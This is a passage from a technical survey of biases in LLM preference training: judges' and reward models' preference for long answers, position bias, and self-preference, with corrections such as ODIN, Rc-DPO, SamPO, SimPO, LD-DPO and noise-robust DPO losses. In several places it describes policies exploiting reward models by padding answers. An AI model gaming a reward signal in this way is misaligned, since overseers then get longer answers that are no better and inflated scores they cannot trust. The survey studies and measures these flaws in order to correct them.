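Huang and colleagues propose to estimate the length bonus instead of guessing it. They assume that the reward is the sum of a true score and a bonus that depends only on length, but the bonus need not be a straight line. Their algorithm takes a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored. At each length, it fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, which produces a smooth curve b̂(|y|) of the typical reward at each length. The corrected difference between two answers is

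r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − [ b̂(|y⁺|) − b̂(|y⁻|) ].

This method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.11 points. Five of the 33 models got worse, none by much more than a point. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, compared with 0.21 under the fixed penalty. Eurus-RM-7B, which the fixed penalty had left unchanged, improved from 37.8 to 11.8 per cent on the gaming measure.

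To test how this affects a policy, Huang and colleagues sampled five answers from the starting model to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They scored the answers with a reward model, then trained with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table gives the results for one of their two reward models, with length-controlled win rates and average lengths in characters.

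| Scores used to label the pairs | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: length | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The fixed penalty already achieved most of the gain on these models, and the more elaborate estimate added only a point or two. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following provide some evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences. DPO with the original reward lowered Llama's average on them from 62.7 to 60.5, while DPO with the regression-corrected reward lowered it only to 61.9, so the correction avoided most of the loss.

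The method's weak point is the assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. In the earlier example of a fair judge, 60 per cent of long answers and 40 per cent of short ones are correct, and a correct answer earns one extra point. Long answers therefore score 0.2 points more on average, and the regression would take 0.2 points off each of them, although the judge has no length bias. At β = 0.5, training on the corrected reward would lower the share of long answers from 50 to 48 per cent, whereas training on the uncorrected reward would raise it to 58 per cent. At β = 0.1, the share would fall to 17 per cent instead of rising to 60. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that lets developers subtract only part of the estimated bonus, but developers can't determine from the scores alone how large that part should be.

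In their own results, the correction lowered the correlation with the later human ranking for two of the eight reward models, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822, which may be a sign of this problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on newer reward models and found that fitting one curve to answers from all prompts can also hide a bias that remains among answers to the same prompt.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

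ODIN, a method from 2024, separates length from quality within the reward model. It puts two scoring heads on one network and trains one to capture the effect of length and the other to score quality without it. Extra terms in the loss push the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and the policy then trains on the quality score alone. The method assumes that a score with no correlation to length is free of length bias, which need not be true. A head that scores medium-length answers above both short and long ones could have zero correlation and still reward length up to a point.

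Two groups re-implemented ODIN to compare it with their own methods, and their results differed. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained a small Qwen2 policy with PPO. When they replaced an ordinary reward model with ODIN, the average answer shrank from 597 to 336 on their length measure, and the win rate against the starting model rose from 40 to 45 per cent. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and also saw answers shrink by about half. But their ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the policy trained on an uncorrected reward and 17.0 per cent for the model before PPO. Both groups had an interest in beating ODIN, and they used different models, so neither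 result settles how well it works. Together, the results do show that halving the length of answers is not a reliable sign of how their quality has changed.

### Pairs that change only length or only content

A more direct remedy is to train the reward model on comparisons where length can't help it pick the better answer. Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs whose winning answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others changed the meaning but kept the length, for example by removing details or substituting information.

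When a reference reward model preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, Kim and colleagues rewrote A at B's length to give A′. If the model then preferred B, length rather than content had probably decided the original verdict. They counted a pair as biased when more than half of such rewrites reversed the verdict, which happened in 47 per cent of pairs. For biased pairs, they added a training pair in which B beats A′. They also made a version of A with worse content but the same length, and added a pair in which A beats it. This produced about 412,000 training pairs in all.

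The two answers in each new pair have about the same length, so a reward model can't improve its predictions by rewarding length. The test used human votes from Chatbot Arena in which the winning answer was much shorter. The original reward model agreed with only 25 per cent of these votes, so it usually picked the longer answer. After further training on the new pairs, it agreed with 49 per cent. The training removed most of the preference for length, but guessing would do equally well on this test. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent, which is also close to guessing.

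The policies improved much more than one would expect from these figures. PPO with the corrected reward model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, almost double the 19.0 per cent with the original. The raw win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent even though the answers were little more than half as long. This gain is hard to reconcile with a reward model that can barely pick the better answer in a standard test. The corrected reward model may have helped mainly by no longer rewarding padding.

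The method relies on rewrites that change one property without changing the other. If GPT-4o mini drops a useful detail when it shortens A, the reward model learns to give no credit for that detail. The corrected labels also come from the reference model's judgments of equal-length answers, so they keep any other biases it has. Moya and colleagues' tie training would avoid the second problem, because a long and a short version of the same answer can be labelled a tie without a model judging them.

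The result also depends on how developers train on the new pairs. Kim and colleagues updated the original reward model with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The updated model still agreed with the voters on 25 per cent of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter response, the same as before.

### The same answer under different prompts

Cai and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. They first trained reward models on human comparisons in which the longer answer won about 60 per cent of the time. When they replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt", the reward models still picked the same answer in 88 to 92 per cent of pairs. Their scores evidently depended little on the question.

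Their remedy teaches the reward model to compare an answer's length with an explicit instruction. For a chosen answer y⁺ of 150 words, they might add "use 100 words or fewer" to the prompt x. The answer violates this new prompt x₁, so it should score lower there than under x. For a rejected answer y⁻, they write a prompt x₂ with a limit that the answer meets, so it should score higher under x₂ than under x. The extra loss is

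L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺) ) ] − λ E[ log σ( r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻) ) ],

where λ sets the weight of the second part. A fixed bonus for long answers cancels out of each difference, because both scores belong to the same answer. The reward model can reduce this loss only by paying attention to the prompt.

Training also includes the original pairs, which carry the judge's full preference for length. With a fully flexible reward model, the bias would survive intact, because the model could learn r* + bφ for ordinary prompts from these pairs and still give prompts with length limits whatever scores the extra loss requires. Any benefit must therefore come from how real models generalise from one kind of prompt to the other.

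Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that each answer was once the longer and once the shorter. Ordinary reward models picked the better answer in 54 to 61 per cent of these pairs, and the new ones in 70 to 73 per cent. In the PPO experiment with the small Qwen2 policy, replacing the ordinary reward model with the new one raised the win rate against the starting model from 40 to 49 per cent and cut the length of answers by more than half.

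The method needs both types of extra pair. With only the chosen or only the rejected answers, accuracy fell back to between 50 and 59 per cent. When the extra pairs showed only violated limits, the reward model learned to lower its score whenever the prompt mentioned a limit, even for answers that met it. Including both types makes this shortcut useless but roughly doubles the number of pairs.

Rc-DPO applies the same idea without a reward model by replacing each score with the policy's implicit reward. In ordinary DPO, the term β log Z cancels because both answers share a prompt, but here the prompts differ. Cai and colleagues therefore write the loss with π(x, y), the joint probability of the prompt and the answer, so the constant is the same for every prompt and still cancels. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Rc-DPO raised the share of wins against the starting model from 43 to 64 per cent and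 shortened the average answer from 248 to 205 on their measure. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it raised the share of wins against the starting model from 28 per cent with ordinary DPO to 45 per cent, still less than half.

### A length term in the DPO loss

Park and colleagues carry the simple length penalty over to DPO. They start from the usual objective with a charge for length:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

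The rest of the derivation follows ordinary DPO, with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α|y| + β log Z.

The last term cancels as before, which leaves the loss

L = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) + α( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) ) ].

The length term has a plus sign, even though it acts as a penalty, because r is the reward behind the judge's labels and the policy should learn only r − α|y|. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term accounts for part of its win, which leaves less for the policy to learn.

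Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and α = 0.01. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives the chosen answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred and the pair a gradient weight of σ(0) = 0.50. Park and colleagues' loss adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the margin, which raises the chance to 73 per cent and lowers the gradient weight to σ(−1) = 0.27. If the chosen answer were 100 tokens shorter, the length term would be −1 and the gradient weight 0.73, or 2.7 times as large.

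In the ideal case, the policy's implicit reward becomes r* + (b − α)|y|, as if developers had subtracted the penalty from an explicit reward. This removes the judge's bias if α equals b. For a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 73 per cent of the time when they differ by 100 tokens, α should be 0.01. For a judge that does so 62 per cent of the time, it should be 0.005. Using 0.01 for the second judge would reverse the bias, and at β = 0.1 the policy would write the shorter of two such answers 99 per cent of the time.

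Park and colleagues tested the loss with Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries. For a given β, it shortened answers without a statistically significant change in the win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Ordinary DPO also produces short answers with a strong penalty of β = 0.5, so it is fairer to compare the methods at the same average length. The new loss reached that length with a smaller β, and its win rates were higher by close to 20 per cent on the dialogues and 15 per cent on the summaries. On the dialogues, the win rate kept rising for two full passes through the data instead of peaking early, as it did with ordinary DPO. The final policy was better than the ordinary one, its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence from the reference model was less than 40 per cent as large.

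Other groups obtained less consistent results with the same loss. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues, the length term shortened the average answer only from 250 to 246 tokens. Cai and colleagues found that it shortened the answers of models that had already learned to follow instructions, but lengthened those of two base models, from 517 to 583 and from 436 to 466. The right α depends on the judge, the data and the model, and none of these studies estimated it from the labels.

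### Counting the tokens differently

Another group of methods changes how DPO sums the implicit reward. These methods correct for the loss's own sensitivity to length but do not change the labels.

The obvious change is to average over tokens instead of summing. Lu and colleagues tried a version that multiplies the averages by the mean length of the two answers, to keep the reward on its usual scale:

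Δ = β · ( T⁺ + T⁻ )/2 · [ s⁺ − s⁻ ],

where T⁺ and T⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the average log-ratios per token. Their preferred method, SamPO, is the one that equalised token counts in the experiment with pairs split by length. It draws m = min(T⁺, T⁻) tokens at random from each answer and adds up their log-ratios.

SamPO is similar to averaging. The expected sum of m random tokens is m times the average, so SamPO amounts to averaging with a different multiplier and some noise. For answers of 200 and 20 tokens, the multiplier is 110 under averaging and 20 under SamPO, so SamPO gives pairs with very unequal lengths less influence. Lu and colleagues argue that averaging also erases the differences between individual tokens. Sampling can miss important tokens, however. In this example, a decisive error in one token of the longer answer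 has only a one in ten chance of being included in any given draw.

On Tulu 2 13B, SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0 to 17.6 per cent, while averaging lowered it to 14.5. But averaging gave shorter answers, with a mean of 283 tokens compared with SamPO's 339. SamPO also helped on Llama 3 8B Instruct, even though ordinary DPO had not lengthened that model's answers. There, SamPO cut answers from 422 to 375 tokens and raised the win rate from 23.2 to 32.0 per cent.

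SimPO, another method from 2024, averages too but drops the reference model. Its reward is

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

the policy's average log-probability per token. Without a reference model, nothing in the reward anchors the policy to its starting point, and the re-tests show how badly this can go. After Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Anthropic dialogues, the average answer was 15 tokens long. Where the preferred answer in the data offered to send some links, the policy wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's in 79 per cent of comparisons, so a high win rate can't rule out that a correction has gone too far. On the Reddit summaries the win rate was 33 per cent, and some summaries were ungrammatical. SimPO did much better on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a length-controlled win rate of 31.3 per cent, nearly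 as high as SamPO's.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the shorter one. With m again the length of the shorter answer, an answer's log-probability becomes

Σ_{t ≤ m} log π(y_t) + w · Σ_{t > m} log π(y_t).

A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and w = 0 ignores the tail. The method assumes that much of what the tail contributes is only length, which is a poor assumption for a worked solution whose conclusion or mistake comes at the end. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers became much shorter as w fell from 1 to 0.5, and their length changed little below that. Quality was highest at 0.5. The best weight ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the three instruction-trained models, so the tail evidently carried real preferences as well as length.

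Liu and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length under DPO mainly to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. In their experiment with the same model, applying the weight only to chosen answers reduced the average length from 393 to 352 tokens. Applying it only to rejected answers reduced it to 351, and applying it to both reduced it to 308. The reductions from weighting only chosen and only rejected answers were nearly equal, which doesn't support their explanation.

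### The DPO corrections side by side

Liu and colleagues also compared the DPO corrections on the same UltraFeedback pairs, using base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The table gives averages over these six models. The same GPT-4 Turbo judge produced the win rates and the MT-Bench scores. The MT-Bench scores go up to 10 and are not adjusted for length.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
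|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.7% | 285 | 6.59 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.8% | 337 | 6.75 |
| Length term (Park and colleagues) | 22.5% | 278 | 6.60 |
| SimPO | 21.7% | 316 | 6.66 |
| SamPO | 23.0% | 316 | 6.70 |
| LD-DPO | 25.4% | 270 | 6.90 |

Park and colleagues' length term removed all the growth in length, whereas SamPO and SimPO removed about 40 per cent of it. This fits the difference in what they correct, because SamPO and SimPO leave the labels' preference for length in place and so should leave some growth. LD-DPO fits less well, because it changes only the loss, yet its answers were shorter than before training in all six cases. It probably also adds some pressure towards brevity.

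DPO with the length term beats ordinary DPO on length-controlled win rate but loses nearly all of DPO's gain on MT-Bench. We can't tell from these scores whether the MT-Bench judge marked the shorter answers down because of its own length bias, or whether the answers had lost something useful and the length adjustment in the win rate hid the loss.

LD-DPO leads on both measures, but the comparison favours it. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of w and chose the one that gave each model the best results, but they list only one setting for each other method. For Park and colleagues' loss they used α = 0.05, five times the value in the worked example. At that setting, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a gradient weight of less than 0.01, so the policy learns almost nothing from it at first. A smaller α might have kept more of the gain on MT-Bench.

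Human evaluation avoids the problem of a shared judge, and Lu and colleagues used it to test SamPO. They trained a model based on Qwen1.5 72B on about 480,000 preference pairs and had a team of 30 annotators mark answers as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers averaged 70.0 per cent before preference training, 72.0 per cent after ordinary DPO and 78.2 per cent after SamPO. The largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, from 73.3 to 83.6 per cent, where an annotator can check the result and has less reason to reward length.

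## Position bias

An ordinary reward model and DPO both score one answer at a time, so neither can learn a judge's preference for the first position. That preference still changes the labels, and its effect on training depends on how the developers ordered the answers.

### How random order turns the bias into noise

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add position to the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge a bonus c for the answer it reads first. The judge then prefers answer A to answer B with probability

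σ( r(A) − r(B) + c ) if A comes first, and σ( r(A) − r(B) − c ) if B comes first.

Here r is everything the judge rewards in the text, including any bonus for length. Suppose A leads by 1 point and c = 1.5. A wins 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 38 per cent when it comes second. If a script chooses the order at random, A wins 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without position bias. A win rate of 65 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.62 points, so in the ideal case both methods learn that gap instead of 1 point.

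The table shows the same calculation for a closer pair and a clearer one. The last column gives the share of an unbiased judge's verdicts that we would have to reverse at random to get the same average.

| True gap | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Learned gap | Equivalent random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 21% | 53% | 0.12 | 20% |
| 1 | 92% | 38% | 65% | 0.62 | 17% |
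| 3 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 2.23 | 5% |

Close pairs lose the largest share of their gap, 40 per cent, while a pair 3 points apart loses about a quarter. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are similar in quality. But Cai, Fan and colleagues prove that a balanced order moves every preference towards 50 per cent without reversing any, so the average never favours the worse answer.

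They also prove that, in general, no set of scores reproduces the averaged preferences exactly. With c = 1.5, a gap of 1 point shrinks to 0.62, so two such gaps add up to about 1.25, but a single gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.37. In practice, a reward model can come close by scaling all its scores down. Multiplying the scores by about 0.6 has the same effect on the policy as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.17. The noise therefore weakens both the judge's length bonus and its preference for quality, and lowering β to compensate strengthens both again.

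A bonus of 1.5 is large, since it would make a judge pick the first of two equally good answers 82 per cent of the time. With c = 0.5 the judge would do so 62 per cent of the time, and the gap in a close pair would shrink by only 6 per cent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of the verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, but 29 questions are too few for a good estimate of c. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) measured a much smaller effect across 15,000 rankings of five answers. The answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9 and 22.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a judge with no position bias. For judges like these, randomising the order of answers leaves very little noise.

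### When one model always comes first

This argument depends on random order. If the script always puts one model's answers first, a judge with c = 1.5 gives that model an extra 1.5 points in every comparison, and both training methods can learn those extra points as a preference for the model's style. Fixed orders occur in real data. Cai, Fan and colleagues note that the original order in PandaLM, a public set of comparisons, is one-sided.

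Developers can sometimes use statistics to separate the effects of quality and position after collecting the verdicts. With only two models in a fixed order, a lead of 1.5 points could come from either, however many verdicts there are. A third model can help. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C. Position alone gives the earlier model a lead of 1.5 points in each comparison. If these leads came from quality, A's lead over C would be the sum of the other two, or 3 points. The 1.5-point shortfall is the position bonus. Showing some pairs in both orders also works, provided that the comparisons link all the models. Developers can make either correction only if they stored the order.

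Cai, Fan and colleagues tested this on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, which saw the answers in both orders. For the five judges most sensitive to order, they kept every verdict from one order and only 5 per cent of those from the other. A model ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while one that estimated each judge's position bonus remained stable. The study gave each model a single score and trained no policies, so it shows that the bias damages the labels but not how much of the bias a policy would learn.

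Choosing which pairs to label can also unbalance the order of answers. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* shows that judge errors that cancel over a full pool of comparisons may no longer cancel when developers select only the most informative comparisons. If the order within each pair is fixed before selection, the selected pairs might put one model's answers first more often. Randomising the order after selection avoids this.

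### Reward models that read both answers

Some reward models take the answers in a particular order. A pairwise reward model takes two answers together and predicts the winner, and a generative one writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If developers train such a model on a judge's verdicts and keep the judge's original answer order, it can learn the position bonus directly. The problem is worse if the training data is formatted so that the chosen answer always comes first, because the model can then predict every label from position alone.

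Developers can prevent this by including each pair in both orders with the same winner. The survey also describes a method by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a model for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

Position bias can distort a pairwise reward model's rewards even when the order is consistent. Suppose the model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed baseline answer and always puts the policy's answer first. With a first-position bonus of c = 1.5, an answer as good as the baseline has an 82 per cent chance of winning, and one that is a point better has a 92 per cent chance. Without the bonus, the chances would be 50 and 73 per cent. All the policy's answers get the same bonus, but it cuts the difference in reward between these two from 23 to 11 percentage points.

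DPO's implicit reward can't acquire an order effect in this way, although DPO's training labels will be noisy if they come from a biased pairwise reward model. We lack direct measurements of how much position bias a pairwise reward model learns from its judge.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Once position bias has become noise, its effect depends on how well each method tolerates wrong labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that random flips distort the ideal solutions of reward-model training and DPO identically. With limited data, DPO tends to overfit pairs that have only one label, but reward models memorise wrong labels too, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026).

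Several losses try to correct for the flips. Let Δ be the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and let ε be the share of labels that the developers believe are wrong. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as probably but not certainly right:

L_conservative = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

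L_robust = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε).

If the flips are random and ε is correct, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. Both corrections also work for an explicit reward model, where Δ is the difference between its scores.

Suppose A truly leads B by 1 point and 20 per cent of the labels are flipped. With unlimited labels, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.57 and the robust loss recovers the true gap of 1. The conservative loss learns a gap of only 0.34, because it further weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened.

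For a pair with a single label, the conservative loss has the advantage of a finite target. At ε = 0.2 it stops separating the answers when Δ reaches 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO never stops. The robust loss is worse than ordinary DPO in this respect. Its gradient weight is σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below 0.33 at ε = 0.2, so it keeps pushing the answers apart however large the gap becomes. Under the bound proved by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, it also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20 per cent flips and 25 times at 40 per cent.

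Wang and colleagues derive a third loss, which has the same form for reward models and DPO:

L_unbiased = −log[ ( e^Δ + a ) / ( e^Δ + 1 ) ], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

This loss gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences. At ε = 0.2 and Δ = −5, the gradient weight is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss. Most of the training signal comes from pairs that the model separates poorly, where position bias makes the labels least reliable.

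All three losses treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. For a judge with c = 1.5, the equivalent flip rate falls from 20 per cent on the closest pairs to 5 per cent on pairs 3 points apart. If developers set ε to 0.2 to suit the close pairs, the robust loss pushes the gap on the clearer pairs towards infinity. This happens because the better answer wins 90 per cent of those comparisons, but could win at most 80 per cent if 20 per cent of the labels were flipped.

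*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also argues that errors in preference data depend on the pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most existing corrections reweight, smooth or filter labels, although some labels should be reversed or treated as showing no preference. "No preference" reasonably describes a close pair whose winner changes with the order of the responses.

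### Tests with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both training methods under the same random noise. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, which gave six pairs, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards. They then flipped each label with a probability of 40 per cent and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average true reward of the final policies.

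| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary loss, the noise harmed the two-stage method more than it harmed DPO. This is weak evidence for DPO because its average reward had fallen to 0.72 after 400 training steps before recovering to 0.88, so stopping earlier could have reversed the order. The conservative loss hurt DPO but helped the reward model, while the robust loss was best for both.

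The experiment also imitates position bias poorly, because it flipped easy and hard pairs at the same rate and left out the closest pairs, where position matters most. The experimenters knew the correct flip rate, which is rarely known in practice. On Anthropic's dialogues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and got the best results with 0.1, although *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39 per cent of that data set's labels are noisy. The two figures may measure different things, since a pair on which people reasonably disagree can look noisy even if its label isn't wrong.

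### Judging in both orders

Developers can also deal with position bias before training by asking the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 after finding that its smaller versions were especially prone to position bias. They read the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" in each order and averaged each answer's two probabilities. They then trained the reward model on these averages, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, instead of on a single winner.

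For the pair with a true gap of 1 and c = 1.5, the averaged label is 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of 0.62. Averaging removes the random effect of answer order, but it leaves the gap smaller than its true value. Averaging also helps DPO, which can use the conservative loss with ε = 0.35 for this pair, making the target gap 0.62 instead of infinite.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would also remove the shrinkage. The judge's log-odds for A are 2.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, and their average is 1. This works only if the judge's stated probabilities match how often it would choose each answer.

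A judge that returns only a letter gives developers less information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. Others may prefer to discard the inconsistent pairs. If the two verdicts are independent, A wins both comparisons 35 per cent of the time and loses both 5 per cent of the time, and the verdicts are inconsistent the remaining 60 per cent of the time. The table compares the results.

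| Treatment of the two verdicts | Pairs kept | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, or count disagreements as ties | 100% | 0.62 |
| Average the log-odds | 100% | 1 |
| Discard inconsistent pairs | 40% | 2 |

Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places cancels the position bonus. But an answer must win twice to count as the winner, which doubles both the gap between the answers and the judge's text biases. A judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers 62 per cent of the time would prefer it in 73 per cent of the pairs that survive the filter. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the filter removes every pair with a gap smaller than the position bonus c, leaving no close comparisons for training.

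Some inconsistent verdicts come from random error. A judge that randomly reverses 10 per cent of its verdicts would disagree with itself on 18 per cent of swapped pairs even if it had no position bias. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, therefore separate out this random flipping before they measure position bias.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. At the prices that Lukassen and colleagues report for five judges from 2026, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $60 to $1,460, depending on the judge. Scoring each answer separately would avoid bias from the order of the answers, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that judges are also sensitive to the order of the criteria and score options in their instructions.

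It is hard to say how much averaging labels over both orders improves the trained policy. Human evaluators preferred the summaries of Lee and colleagues' policy to those of the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a policy trained on human labels. Labels averaged over both orders can therefore work well, but this result doesn't isolate the contribution of the second call. *HRLAIF* (2024) also averages each answer's scores over both orders and reports better labels. To test the effect directly, researchers could have one judge with a strong position bias label the same pairs in fixed, random and both orders, then train policies on each set of labels with both DPO and the two-stage method. Without such a test, the comparison between the two methods relies on artificially flipped labels.

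## Judges that favour their own writing

Shuffling the order of the answers turns position bias into noise, but it doesn't reduce self-preference, because an answer's style is the same in either position. Self-preference can enter the labels only if one answer in a pair resembles the judge's writing more than the other does. That answer may come from the judge itself, a model in the same family, a model trained on the judge's output, or an unrelated model with a similar style. Even if the policy wrote both answers, the judge can favour the one closer to its own style.

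### A preference for familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 points was the largest of the eight, but it may overstate the bias. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of these comparisons, so the exceptions probably include many careless or nearly indifferent votes that a fair judge would also disagree with.

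The judges were not told who had written the answers, so Wataoka and colleagues suspected that self-preference was a preference for familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. A model's own text usually has lower perplexity for that model than other text does. Four of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written one of the answers. The explanation remains untested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available.

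A newer test found a much weaker effect. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models through fine-tuning and DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token to the other family's base model, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25 per cent less surprising. The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. With length held fixed, OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points in an average pair, and training added less than one point. Zephyr showed no such preference. The test used only ten story prompts, so training could still have increased the preference by up to 2.7 points in an average pair.

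Another explanation is that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and favouritism. The two explanations have similar consequences for training, because a judge that isn't told who wrote a text can recognise its own only by features that a trained model could also learn.

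*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own work when it isn't in their own words. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story constraints from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. But the judges showed no overall self-preference once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This suggests that the bias depends largely on wording.

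Judges gave a selection about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt called it their own and 4.5 when it credited another language model, regardless of who had actually made it. Developers who leave authors' names in the judge's prompt may therefore raise the scores of all the answers the judge wrote. Since those answers share a style, both training methods can turn this bonus into a preference for that style.

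### Favouritism or better answers

A strong judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, and a weak one may do so because it can't tell which is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests the second possibility on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. As a control, it replaces that answer with another model's, also wrong or inferior, and checks whether the judge votes for the replacement as often. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5 per cent chance of being better, almost exactly what it gave the replacements. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0 per cent, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference.

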